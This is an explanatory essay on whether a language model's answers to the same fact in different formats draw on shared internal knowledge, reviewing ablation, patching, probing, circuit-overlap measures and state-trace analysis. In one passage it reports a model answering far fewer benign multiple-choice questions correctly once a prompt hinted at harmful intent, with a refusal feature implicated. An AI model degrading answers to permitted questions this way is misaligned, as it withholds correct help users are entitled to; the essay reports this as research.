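# When do two language-model answers draw on the same internal knowledge?

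## What would it mean for two answers to draw on the same knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. During training it learns many facts, and users can retrieve many of them by asking, so researchers often describe a model as a knowledge base, something like a database that takes queries in ordinary English. A well-built database has one entry for the capital of France. Every query about the capital uses that entry, so the answers agree, and correcting the entry corrects them all. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, call this a "single source of truth" and conclude from training-time and ablation experiments that language models lack it.

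If each way of asking draws on separate knowledge, a test that uses only one way shows only part of what a model has learned, and an engineer who removes a fact for one way of asking may leave it intact for another. Philosophers call an agent's beliefs fragmented when different bodies of information guide the agent in different circumstances without the agent combining them. A model that names Paris in reply to an open question but rejects it in a quiz may be an example. But to decide whether two answers come from the same knowledge, we first need to define "the same", and there are at least four defensible definitions.

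An answer format is the way someone asks for a fact (some papers call it a "task"). Here is the Paris fact in four formats.

| Answer format | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital of France is" | Paris |
| Open question | "What is the capital of France?" | Paris |
| Multiple choice | The open question, followed by four lettered cities with Paris second | B |
| True/false check | "Paris is the capital of France. True or false?" | True |

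Only the first two end in the word "Paris". In multiple choice, the prompt already contains the word, and the model has to find the letter beside it. In the true/false check, the prompt contains the whole fact, and the right answer changes to "False" if Paris is replaced with Lyon. Elhelo and colleagues also use a fill-in-the-blank sentence and a negative multiple-choice question, where the right answer is the option that is *not* the capital, so a model that knows the fact has to use that knowledge to avoid Paris.

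### From stored fact to written answer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model, and each layer adds something to them. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

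Attention heads and feed-forward neurons make most of the additions to the hidden state. An attention head moves information between positions. At the last word of "The capital of France is", for example, a head may bring in information from the position of "France". A neuron in a feed-forward layer (usually called an MLP layer, for multilayer perceptron) works at a single position. It becomes active when the hidden state there contains a certain pattern, and then adds its own vector, scaled by how active it is. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token of the answer is chosen using those probabilities.

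A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it processes a prompt. They stay fixed once training ends, but the model computes new hidden states for each prompt. So a fact that the model has learned but is not currently using can only be in the weights, while a fact in use should leave some trace in the hidden states.

That gives a rough route from fact to answer, with four stages:

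1. The weights hold some link between France, capitals and Paris (the store).
2. A prompt that contains "France" and "capital" activates neurons and heads, which together write something that stands for Paris into a hidden state (retrieval).
3. The model works out what this particular prompt requires. For the open question there is little left to do. For multiple choice it must match the retrieved city to an option, and for the true/false check it must compare the retrieved city with the one in the statement (decision).
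4. The model produces a token: "Paris", "B" or "True" (the written answer).

These stages are an idealization. A trained network may not keep them separate, and a true/false check could in principle rely on the familiarity of "Paris" and "France" as a pair, without retrieving the capital. But the stages are still useful for showing that whether two answers draw on "the same knowledge" can depend on which stage is meant. An open question and a multiple-choice question might use the same store and the same retrieval and differ only at the decision. Or the weights might hold the fact twice, in two sets of neurons that respond to different formats but write the same Paris vector. The two answers would then have different stores but the same retrieved content.

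### Three tools and four standards

Researchers have three main ways to find out what happens along the route. The first is ablation, which means switching off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and running the model again. If the model no longer answers "Paris", that answer depended on the component.

Patching means copying a hidden state or a component's output from one run of the model into another. Elhelo and colleagues, for instance, replace "France" in a prompt with a meaningless placeholder, so that nothing in the prompt identifies the country. They then paste in the outputs of selected components from a run with the original prompt. If the model answers "Paris" again, those components carried enough of the fact to restore the answer.

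A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read some property from a model's hidden states, such as whether the statement in the prompt is true. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it, because training a probe changes nothing inside the model.

With these tools one can state four standards for sameness:

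- On the shared-parts standard, two answers share knowledge if they depend on the same components or features (a feature is a direction in the hidden state that researchers take to stand for one property).
- On the common-readout standard, two answers share knowledge if one linear probe reads the same variable from the hidden states of both.
- On the interchange standard, two answers share knowledge if the state carrying the fact in one can replace its counterpart in the other with the predicted effect.
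- On the joint-change standard, two answers share knowledge if changing the fact through one format changes it in the other.

These standards can give different results, as they do for the model with two copies of the Paris fact. Its two answers fail the shared-parts standard because different neurons supply them. They may well pass the common-readout and interchange standards, because both sets of neurons write the same vector, so a probe or patch that works on one will work on the other. They are likely to fail the joint-change standard, since an edit that overwrites one copy can leave the other unchanged. All of these results are correct, and the choice of standard depends on its purpose. A database engineer who cares about corrections should presumably use joint change, while someone monitoring a model's hidden states as it answers has more reason to use common readout.

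### Why right and wrong answers do not settle it

All of this requires access to the model's internals. Neither a match nor a mismatch between answers to the same question in two formats settles whether they draw on the same knowledge, though that comparison would be much easier to make.

Two answers can agree without drawing on the same knowledge. A model with two copies of a fact answers "Paris" and "B", both correct, and so does a model with one copy, so the two models can't be told apart by their answers. Duplicates are plausible because a famous fact appears in the training text in many forms, including running prose and quiz questions, and the network could learn each form separately. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that when a fact appears in two formats together in their own training data, this is not evidence of shared storage.

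Two answers can disagree even when they draw on the same store of knowledge. Suppose the model holds each fact once, with some strength $s$. A multiple-choice prompt displays the answer, so the model succeeds whenever $s$ is above 1. An open question is harder, and the model succeeds only when $s$ is above 2. The two answers therefore disagree when $s$ is between 1 and 2.

| Strength of the fact | Multiple choice | Open question |
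|---|---|---|
| $s$ below 1 | wrong | wrong |
| $s$ between 1 and 2 | right | wrong |
| $s$ above 2 | right | right |

A fact with $s = 1.5$ gets inconsistent answers, although by construction there is only one store behind them. The formats differ in access, meaning whether they retrieve a fact that the model has stored.

It is easy to underestimate how much inconsistency this little model can explain. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, put 100 questions on maternity and infant care to three models that are now old, both as multiple choice and as questions to answer in a sentence. All three did better on multiple choice, and there were many questions that a model got right in that format and wrong in the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.33 for ChatGLM-6B and 0.7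 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Li and colleagues call these values remarkably low. But imagine a model that gets 80 of the 100 questions right in multiple choice and 40 right in the other format, where all 40 lie among the 80, exactly as the two thresholds require. The correlation between its two columns of rights and wrongs is about 0.41. So a correlation near 0.4 is compatible with a single store and no noise whatever. (This doesn't show that GPT-4 had a single store, only that the correlation can't rule one out.)

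The two-threshold model rules out only one pattern, in which the language model gets a fact right as an open question but wrong in multiple choice. This would require $s$ to be both above 2 and below 1. If such reversals turn up reliably, they are strong evidence against this particular single-store model.

The word "reliably" matters because a model can fail a multiple-choice question for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested. When Li and colleagues swapped the first two wrong options and kept the correct answer last, the distribution of answers changed significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset they tried. A model that favors the first option will sometimes answer incorrectly even when it could have stated the fact. Averaging over positions and wordings corrects for this. Elhelo and colleagues do so with ten paraphrases per fact and format, and they rotate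 the correct answer through every position.

Such averaging does not rule out every explanation based on a single store, since the thresholds may vary from fact to fact. For example, the model might store the capital of Australia with a strength of 2.5, which is enough to answer the open question. If the multiple-choice options include Sydney, and Sydney is plausible enough to raise the threshold for this question to 3, the model will answer "Canberra" to the open question but pick the wrong letter every time, even though both answers draw on the same store. A fair test would therefore vary the wrong options as well.

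Skill at a format can also vary with the kind of item. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran 22 models on lettered and cloze versions of eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In the lettered version, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. In the cloze version, it sees only the question, and its answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the models averaged 89.1% correct with letters and 62.6% with cloze. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the likeliest continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. These are averages over whole benchmarks, HellaSwag has little to do with stored facts, and cloze scoring is not quite the same as asking an open question. Still, the results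 make it seem unlikely that each format has a single fixed threshold for all items.

Lee and colleagues also found that putting a few worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap, mostly by improving performance in the weaker format, though even ten examples often failed to close it. The examples concern other questions, so they are very unlikely to supply the missing answers, but they do give the model practice in the format. This suggests that part of the original gap came from trouble accessing knowledge the model already had.

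### The same problem in memory research

Psychologists encountered the same problem decades ago when comparing recall (producing a word), which corresponds to the open question, with recognition (picking it out), which corresponds to multiple choice. Most people would expect recognition to be easier, and some prominent theories of memory implied that anyone who can recall a word will also recognize it. These theories match the two-threshold model, and the forbidden cell is recalling a word without recognizing it.

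People sometimes fail to recognize words they can recall, a combination that was supposed to be ruled out. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had sixteen people learn 48 word pairs until they could get through the list twice without a mistake. He then tested whether they recognized the second word of each pair, and they missed about 10% of the words they had just shown they knew. He attributed this to the first word of a pair being a better cue for the second than the second word itself. In 1973 Tulving and Thomson generalized this into the principle of encoding specificity, which holds that how a person takes something in determines what is stored in memory, and what is stored determines which cues will retrieve it.

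*Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory* (1978) tested what people already knew, so it is perhaps a closer analogue for knowing the capital of France than experiments on word lists learned in a laboratory. Fifty-four students first read a list of 32 surnames and circled those of people who had been famous before 1950. Later they saw given names with a short description and filled in the surnames. They had failed to circle 53.4% of the names they filled in correctly. They don't seem to have been too cautious in circling names, since they circled more than twice as many wrong names on the first test as they wrote on the second.

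There is even a formula for how loosely the two tests hang together. Tulving and Wiseman had fitted it in 1975 to 40 conditions from 12 experiments with word lists, and the surnames followed it about as well as the word lists had:

$$P(\text{recognized} \mid \text{recalled}) = P(\text{recognized}) + 0.5\,[P(\text{recognized}) - P(\text{recognized})^2]$$

Suppose people recognize half of all the items. If recall and recognition were independent, people would also recognize half of the items they can recall. If a single strength determined performance on both tests and recognition had the lower threshold, they would recognize every item they can recall. The formula gives 62.5%, which is much closer to the 50% expected under independence than to the 100% expected under a single strength.

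Psychologists did not conclude that people keep separate memories for recall and recognition. Tulving held that there is one trace, and that a copy of the word may be a bad cue for it. The 1978 paper favors a rival view, tagging theory, as simpler. On this theory, a surname like "Walker" can have several nodes in a person's mental dictionary, and the bare name may lead to a different node than the description does. It is not obvious whether this amounts to one store reached in two ways or two small stores, and the two copies of the Paris fact in a transformer raise the same ambiguity.

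Another result challenges the idea that a memory has a single strength. Matuschak's *Transfer-appropriate processing* summarizes a 1977 experiment by Morris, Bransford and Franks in which some people judged what words meant and others judged whether they rhymed. Thinking about meaning usually leads to better memory, but the people who had judged rhymes did better on a test that involved rhyme. A memory's strength therefore has to be described relative to a particular test. This evidence shows that such reversals happen in human memory, and that psychologists have explained them without assuming a separate store for each test, but it doesn't show how a transformer stores facts.

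### A formal test, and its limits

The two-threshold model is one of many single-strength models. Others could replace the thresholds with gradual slopes or let the formats differ in other ways. Psychologists can test all of these models at once with state-trace analysis, which Bamber introduced in 1979. Ashby and Bamber (2022) give the mathematics in *State trace analysis*.

Suppose that a single quantity $\theta$ varies from fact to fact and that performance in each format depends on it, with $x = g_1(\theta)$ for multiple choice and $y = g_2(\theta)$ for the open question. Here $x$ and $y$ could be the share of paraphrases that the model answers correctly. The argument assumes only that neither $g_1$ nor $g_2$ decreases as $\theta$ increases. If the model does better on one fact than on another in multiple choice, the first fact must have the higher $\theta$, so the model cannot do worse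 on it in the open question. In a plot of $y$ against $x$ with one point per fact, no point can therefore be lower than a point to its left.

This also means the simpler example needs correcting, because a reversal alone doesn't rule out a single strength. Multiple choice might just be the harder format for that language model. But no model in the family can account for one fact doing better than a second in multiple choice but worse on the open question. With real data, statistical tests can check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

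The method requires stronger evidence than the usual ones. Psychologists had relied on two kinds of dissociation: the single dissociation, in which some factor affects one task but not another, and the double dissociation, in which two factors do this in opposite directions. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce both patterns, and proposed looking for a nonmonotonic relation between the tasks instead. The same caution applies to a statistical interaction between fact and format, which Elhelo and colleagues report for one of their models, because a single strength will produce an interaction whenever it raises the score faster in one format than in the other.

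One limit of a state-trace plot is its assumption that greater strength never worsens performance. Ashby and Bamber give examples from research on categorization in which a single quantity first improves performance on a task and then worsens it, so the curve rises and falls even though only one quantity varies. The same might well happen in language models. In negative multiple choice, a strong link between France and Paris could make the model more likely to choose the letter beside Paris, which is the wrong answer there.

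The other, more serious limit, as Ashby and Bamber insist, is that the method counts the quantities that vary, not the underlying systems. Two separate copies of every fact would still give a single rising curve if their strengths went up and down together, for instance because both depend on how often the fact occurs in the training text. A single system can also give more than one curve. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, showed this with a small neural network that learned to predict sequences. They trained copies of it on two kinds of sequence, at two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far the connections shift after each error), and plotted success on one kind against success on the other as training went on. The two learning rates produced two distinct curves, even though the network had only one system, because the amount of training and the learning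 rate both varied. If a language model's facts were ordered differently in two formats, something besides a single strength would have to be varying, but it could be skill at the format just as easily as the strength of a second copy of the fact.

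## Do the two answers use the same neurons, attention heads or features?

The shared-parts standard is the most literal of the four. To apply it, a researcher ablates each component in turn while the model answers an open question, and ranks the components by how much each ablation hurts the answer. The researcher then adds components to a set, starting from the top of the ranking, until the set is enough to restore the answer. Researchers call such a set a circuit, and usually count the connections between components as part of it. Repeating the procedure for a second format gives a second circuit to compare with the first.

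Yao, Zhang and colleagues found circuits for facts in GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model (*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, 2024). They removed connections one at a time and kept only those whose removal hurt the prediction. With less than 10% of the connections left, the model kept over 70% of its performance, while random sets of the same size failed completely. So a small part of a network can be enough to produce a fact, and it makes sense to ask whether two formats rely on the same part.

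### Measuring overlap

Let $A$ be the set of components for one answer and $B$ the set for the other. The two usual measures are

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad\qquad \text{containment} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

Intersection-over-union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing. Containment is less affected by a difference in size. If one answer needs 20 components and the other needs those 20 plus 80 more, IoU is only 0.2 but containment is 1.

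Rank correlation needs no cut-off because it compares the order of all the components in the two rankings. But most components hardly matter to any given answer, so a high correlation may mostly reflect the order of the irrelevant ones. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) encountered this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* when they compared two fast methods of scoring connections against exact patching, which is slow. The method whose full ranking was closer to the exact one was often worse at finding a set of connections that could do the task.

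Some overlap will occur by chance. Two random sets of $K$ components from a pool of $N$ share $K^2/N$ components on average. If each set holds a fraction $f$ of the pool, the IoU expected by chance is roughly $f/(2-f)$, which is 0.05 when $f$ is a tenth and 0.33 when $f$ is a half. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without the sizes of the sets and the pool.

This baseline assumes that all components are equally likely to be picked, which is rarely true. If important heads cluster in certain layers, two unrelated tasks will share more of them than the formula predicts. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the heads behind sycophancy with those behind lying. To account for clustering, it also shuffles the heads within each layer and recomputes the overlap. It sets $K$ to about $\sqrt{N}$, so that chance alone gives about one shared head.

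Details of the procedure can affect the measured overlap even more than the baseline does. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports high overlap between the attention heads selected in a dense model and those selected in a version where 75% of the weights are zero. But many heads had tied scores, and the program always broke ties the same way. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell to about 0.03.

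The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using two methods that approximate patching. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, whereas one of the methods gave 0.56 for circuits of different tasks. An IoU from one method therefore shouldn't be compared with an IoU from another.

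### Short answers and long answers

The most direct application to facts is *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, by ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025). They wrote 3,000 short questions, five on each of 600 topics, with the help of another language model. For each topic they also wrote one long question that asked for all five facts. For instance, a model might have to state when the First Punic War took place, either alone or along with four other facts about the Punic Wars. For most of the 16 models tested, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong about a fact 73–78% of the time, largely because both were wrong. When only one answer was right, it was usually the short one.

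For the comparison of circuits, ul Islam and colleagues used four Qwen models with 60 facts each, 240 pairs of answers in all. In half of the pairs both answers were right, and in the other half only one was. They ablated every attention head and MLP layer and measured the change in the logit of an answer token (the score that the model later converts into a probability):

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{base}} - \text{logit}_{\text{ablated}}}{\text{logit}_{\text{base}}}$$

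They then added components in order of importance until the set recovered at least 90% of the original logit. Because most answers have several tokens, they matched the short answer's tokens with the long answer's to maximize total similarity, then averaged the similarities.

| | Right in both forms | Right in one form only |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.316 | 0.272 |
| Containment | 0.552 | 0.499 |

The differences are statistically significant but small. If every set had 100 components, an IoU of 0.316 would mean about 48 shared components and an IoU of 0.272 about 43. Consistent answers would then share about five more components than inconsistent ones, but still fewer than half.

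Two random sets of 100 from a pool of 1,000 components would share 10 on average, so both figures would be far above chance. Li and Subramani count 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in Qwen3 4B, the largest of the four models, so a pool of 1,000 is about right for it. Smaller models have smaller pools. Gemma 2 2B, which was not one of the four, has only 234 components, and two random sets of 100 would share 43 on average.

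ul Islam and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from six similarity measures whether a pair of answers was consistent. The abstract gives its accuracy as 78% and the body of the paper as 76%, where guessing would give 50%. The body also reports how well the scores separate the two groups, as an area under the curve (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). All six measures together reached 0.81, while the rank correlation of attention heads alone reached 0.83. The other five measures apparently added nothing.

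This comparison may not support their conclusion that inconsistent answers come from different internal routes. When a model gets a fact right in one form and wrong in the other, it has written two different answers, perhaps "241 BCE" and "241 AD". Components that help to write "BCE" may do nothing for "AD", so the two sets of components could differ for that reason alone.

How to interpret the five-component gap therefore depends on which token the ablation scores. The method description mentions the "gold token", which suggests the correct answer. But the appendix describes matching each short answer to a span of the model's own long response, and the component sets are checked by whether they recover the original token. This suggests that the ablation scores the model's own words, right or wrong. If so, different output words could account for some or all of the gap, even if the model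 stores the fact in the same place. If the ablation does score the correct token in both answers, then in one of them it measures support for a word the model didn't write, which is not quite the same as finding the components behind the answer.

### What multiple choice adds

Correct short and long answers contain roughly the same words, but a multiple-choice answer is worded differently from an open one because the model has to turn "Paris" into "B". This step, called symbol binding, uses components that producing an open answer doesn't require.

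An early study, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024), includes a test that states the answer in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to know it already: "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colors. Every model tested could name the color when the question was open-ended, but some of the weaker ones could not reliably pick its letter, so those failures must come from the multiple-choice format.

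Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for where the answer letter comes from. They took two prompts with the right option in different places and patched the hidden state at the last token from one run into the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, patching layer 24 switched the answer to the other prompt's letter. Across the models they studied, one to three middle layers had this effect, mainly through their attention heads, and a few later heads then raised the letter's probability. The key layers were largely the same for the color task and for much harder benchmarks. Two multiple-choice answers may therefore overlap largely in components for producing letters, whatever the questions are about.

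This method uses only the last token, so it could miss a choice made earlier in the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also probed earlier tokens in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as the models answered school science questions. In the middle layers, the probe could already identify the right option from the hidden state at the line break after the last option. To test whether this signal represented an option or a letter, they shuffled the letters and left the options in place. At the line break, the probe still predicted the right option's position but failed to predict its new letter. Just before the answer, it predicted the new letter but not the position. This suggests that the model first settles on an option and later binds it to a letter.

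The evidence that the model uses the early signal is weaker. Wong and colleagues patched just the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. Patching it at the line break had almost no effect on the answer, but patching it at the last token before the letter had a large effect. They take this to mean that the early signal doesn't control the answer by itself. The model may also keep the information at other positions, which the patch left unchanged. Both models are fairly small, and larger ones may do this differently.

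Researchers also disagree about how a model chooses an option. One proposal is that a "correct answer" feature becomes active on the right option as the model reads it, and that attention heads then attend to the option with that feature. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1% when a sentence before the question suggested that the user meant harm. In about 93% of these cases, the feature was still more active on the correct option, but the heads often failed to attend to that option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

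But such a feature can't be the whole explanation. A transformer's hidden state at one position depends only on the text up to that position. If the options come before the question, the model can't mark the right one as it reads it. Nor can it do so for the first option in a question like "Which of these cities is furthest north?", because whether that option is right depends on the other three. A model that answers these questions correctly must use some other method for them, though it could still use the feature where it is available.

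In the Paris example, if the model looks up France's capital while reading the options and marks "Paris" as correct, the multiple-choice answer may well use the same retrieval components as the open answer. If the model compares the options only at the end, it might rely on how strongly it associates each city with "France", and use different components. Either way, the letter-binding heads will lower the IoU, so a low IoU between an open and a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence that the two draw on separate knowledge.

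### Overlap may come from generic machinery

A high IoU can overstate how much knowledge the two answers share. Some components are needed for nearly everything a model does, so they will turn up in both sets even if the answers have no knowledge in common.

Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuits for simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject or naming a capital's country. For every pair of tasks, the two circuits shared at least a quarter of their combined attention heads and MLP layers (a node IoU of at least 0.25). In a more demanding test, they left one task's circuit intact, overwrote everything outside it with activity from a different prompt, and checked how well the model could do the other task.

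Overlap predicted the result well when it was very high or very low, and poorly in between. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category (diamonds are gems) had an IoU of 0.58. On a scale where 1 means as good as the task's own circuit, the category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the categories. IoU is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains why it did better on the other's task.

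In a case closer to one fact in two formats, the same study compared prompts like "Tirana, the capital of" and "Albania, whose capital", which ask for the same fact in opposite directions. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 40% of their connections by IoU, compared with 5–15% for most pairs of tasks, and each circuit worked well on the other task. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 small handles the two kinds of prompt similarly. But each circuit came from examples about many countries, so the overlap doesn't show that the model has a single entry for Albania.

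Li and Subramani tested more recent models on tasks as different as addition and school science questions. With one of their two methods, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as ablating the task's own circuit, and the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

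Two answers can differ even when the components behind them overlap completely. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) examines a model whose answer is right or wrong depending on the prompt's format. At a coarse level, the circuits behind the right and wrong answers shared all their main connections. They differed in how active particular neurons were, which a comparison of sets of components doesn't measure. One neuron was five times as active for the right answer, and another was four times as active for the wrong one.

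To compare answers in different formats, suppose each answer depends on 100 components, of which 40 are needed for any text, 50 are needed for the format, and 10 hold the fact.

| Pair of answers | Shared components | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Same format, different facts | 90 | 0.82 |
| Different formats, same fact, one store | 50 | 0.33 |
| Different formats, same fact, two stores | 40 | 0.25 |
| Different formats, different facts | 40 | 0.25 |

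Two unrelated facts in one format overlap much more than the same fact in two formats, even when the model has only one store. The difference between one store and two is only 0.08. A chance baseline is of little use here, because it would be about 0.05 with a pool of 1,000, and all four rows are far above that. The right baseline is the last row, so a researcher testing whether two formats share a fact should compare their overlap for the same fact with their overlap for different facts. Ul Islam and colleagues instead compare consistent with inconsistent answers.

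### Neurons and features

One remedy is to compare smaller parts. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and two answers that depend on the same layer might depend on different neurons in it. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's neurons did, and the neurons of different tasks hardly overlapped.

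Different examples of the same task also shared few neurons. On average, about 4% of the neurons behind a single answer belonged to the set that recurred in at least half of the examples. For whole heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 78% or 89%, depending on the method. Low neuron overlap between an open question and a true/false check is therefore weak evidence that they draw on different knowledge, unless two open questions about the same fact overlap more. The two open questions would ideally be paraphrases of each other, because some of the variation between examples comes from their different answers.

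The evidence for shared neurons is better in arithmetic. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same sums as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. For each format, they ranked the neurons in every later layer by how much patching them changed the answer. The overlap between the three top lists was highest with 50 to 100 neurons per layer, then fell as the lists grew longer. This is hard to explain by chance, which would only make the overlap rise with list length. It looks as if the three formats share their most important neurons and differ more in the less important ones.

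I would be cautious about extending this to facts.

The model computes sums, but it has to have stored a fact like the capital of France. All three formats also end in the same number, and Naganna and colleagues looked only at the last token and, in the largest model, only at layers 16 and up. The formats would share neurons there that help write "42" even if the model had reached 42 in different ways. An open question and a true/false check end in different words, so they wouldn't share neurons for this reason.

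Features might also be a better unit than neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To deal with this, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are separate small networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If there were a feature for "capital of France", it might recur in every format.

The published overlaps are mostly low, though they come from different tasks and not from one fact in several formats:

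- *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares four tasks that a model solves using information in the prompt. The highest IoU between two tasks was 0.40 with one type of autoencoder (TopK) and 0.13 with another (ReLU). None of the selected features was also in the set for linking cities to countries.
- *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports an overlap of 12–18% between families of spatial reasoning tasks.
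- In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of features behaved much like circuits made of neurons. They were about as specific to a task, and only slightly more consistent from one example to the next.

The gap between 0.40 and 0.13 suggests that the result depends on the dictionary as well as the model. The lack of any overlap with the city features is more interesting. Matching an option to its letter also relies on information in the prompt, so the features for handling multiple choice may be quite separate from the features for the fact itself. If so, researchers could exclude the multiple-choice features before comparing formats, but results from four other tasks aren't enough to assume the two sets are separate.

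Languages offer a comparison in which the content stays the same and the form changes. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, the overlap between languages was partial when the features were ranked by how often they were active, and substantially lower when they were ranked by their effect on the answer. A feature can be active in both languages and matter in only one. On the other side, *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes neurons that store a fact independently of language. The two works study different units and different kinds of task, so they don't strictly contradict each other. (Some researchers look for attention heads that carry a concept in any format, but they do so by comparing what the heads write, which is closer to the common-readout standard.)

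### Missing overlap may come from redundant copies

A knowledge neuron is an MLP neuron that helps a model express a particular fact. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* reports that some facts have several such neurons and that the model needs only one of them to be active, for example to complete "The capital of Tanzania is" with "Dodoma". The paper calls these degenerate knowledge neurons, borrowing a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. Unlike exact duplicates, each may also store other facts, so deleting one could damage those.

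Redundancy is a problem for any method that ablates one component at a time. Suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ can each supply the answer "Dodoma". Ablating either one alone changes nothing, because the other still works, so both get an importance of zero and the ranking misses where the fact is stored. In practice, the backup may be slightly worse than the original, so one of the two gets a small score. If $a$ is a little more active for open questions and $b$ for true/false checks, the set of important neurons for open questions will contain $a$ and the set for true/false checks will contain $b$. The two sets then have no overlap where the fact is stored, although either neuron could serve either format.

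Whole circuits can also differ while apparently using the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines text-copying circuits that differ depending on the inputs used to find them. The attention heads shared by all these circuits include a disproportionate number of the heads known to carry out copying. In Pythia-1.4b, the shared heads included all 25 with the typical attention pattern for copying.

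A researcher has to ablate components in groups and test every format each time to distinguish redundancy from separate stores. If $a$ and $b$ are backups for each other, both formats will still work when either component is removed, but will break when both components are removed. If they are separate stores, removing $a$ will break only the open question and removing $b$ only the true/false check. Elhelo and colleagues do something close to this by training a mask that switches off many components at once for one fact in one format.

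## Can the parts behind one format be removed without harming the others?

If a language model keeps a separate copy of a fact for each format, it should be possible to delete the multiple-choice copy and have the model still answer the open question. Elhelo and colleagues did something like this in four models, and they also tracked facts through training to see when the models began to answer correctly in each format. Their June 2026 study is probably the strongest case so far for separate stores. The deletions are convincing, but they might also be possible in a model with a single store.

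### When facts appear during training

Suppose a model can complete "The capital of France is" and has also learned to handle multiple-choice questions in general. If both formats draw on one store, one would expect it to pick Paris from a list of four cities as well. Elhelo and colleagues call this co-emergence. They tested for it in OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released copies of the models saved at many points in training (checkpoints). The rule is

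$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\ E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

Here $E(f,t)$ is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact $f$ in format $t$, and $E(f,\bar t)$ is the first at which it does so in any other format. $E(\cdot,t)$ is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives at least a quarter of all the facts in format $t$. So if the model first reliably gives the Paris fact as a completion at checkpoint 10, and first reliably gives a quarter of the facts in multiple choice at checkpoint 20, it should pick Paris in multiple choice by checkpoint 20. "Reliably" means that the first token of the right answer has an average probability above 0.6 after a correction for guessing, which is a raw probability above 0.70 in a four-option question.

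For the smaller model, they used 105 checkpoints, six formats and 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They excluded 349 of the resulting 1,380 fact-format pairs. In half of those, the fact had first appeared in that format, so there was no earlier format for it to co-emerge with. In the rest, by the time the rule applied, the model had lost either the fact in the other formats or its competence in this one. They dropped these only when the pair would otherwise have broken the rule, which favors the single-store hypothesis.

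Even so, 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs broke the rule, and 50.3% did in the 32B model. Looser and stricter definitions of "reliably" gave rates between 33.5% and 50.9%.

This result is weaker evidence against a single store than it looks, because of the quarter mark. In the two-threshold model, a fact needs a strength of 1 for multiple choice and 2 for an open question. If strengths grow at different speeds during training, many facts will still be between 1 and 2 when a quarter of them have passed 2. The language model then counts as competent at open questions, but it can answer those in-between facts only in multiple choice. Each of them breaks the rule, even though there is only one store by construction. The rule therefore tests the assumption of a single store together with the assumption that all formats are about equally demanding.

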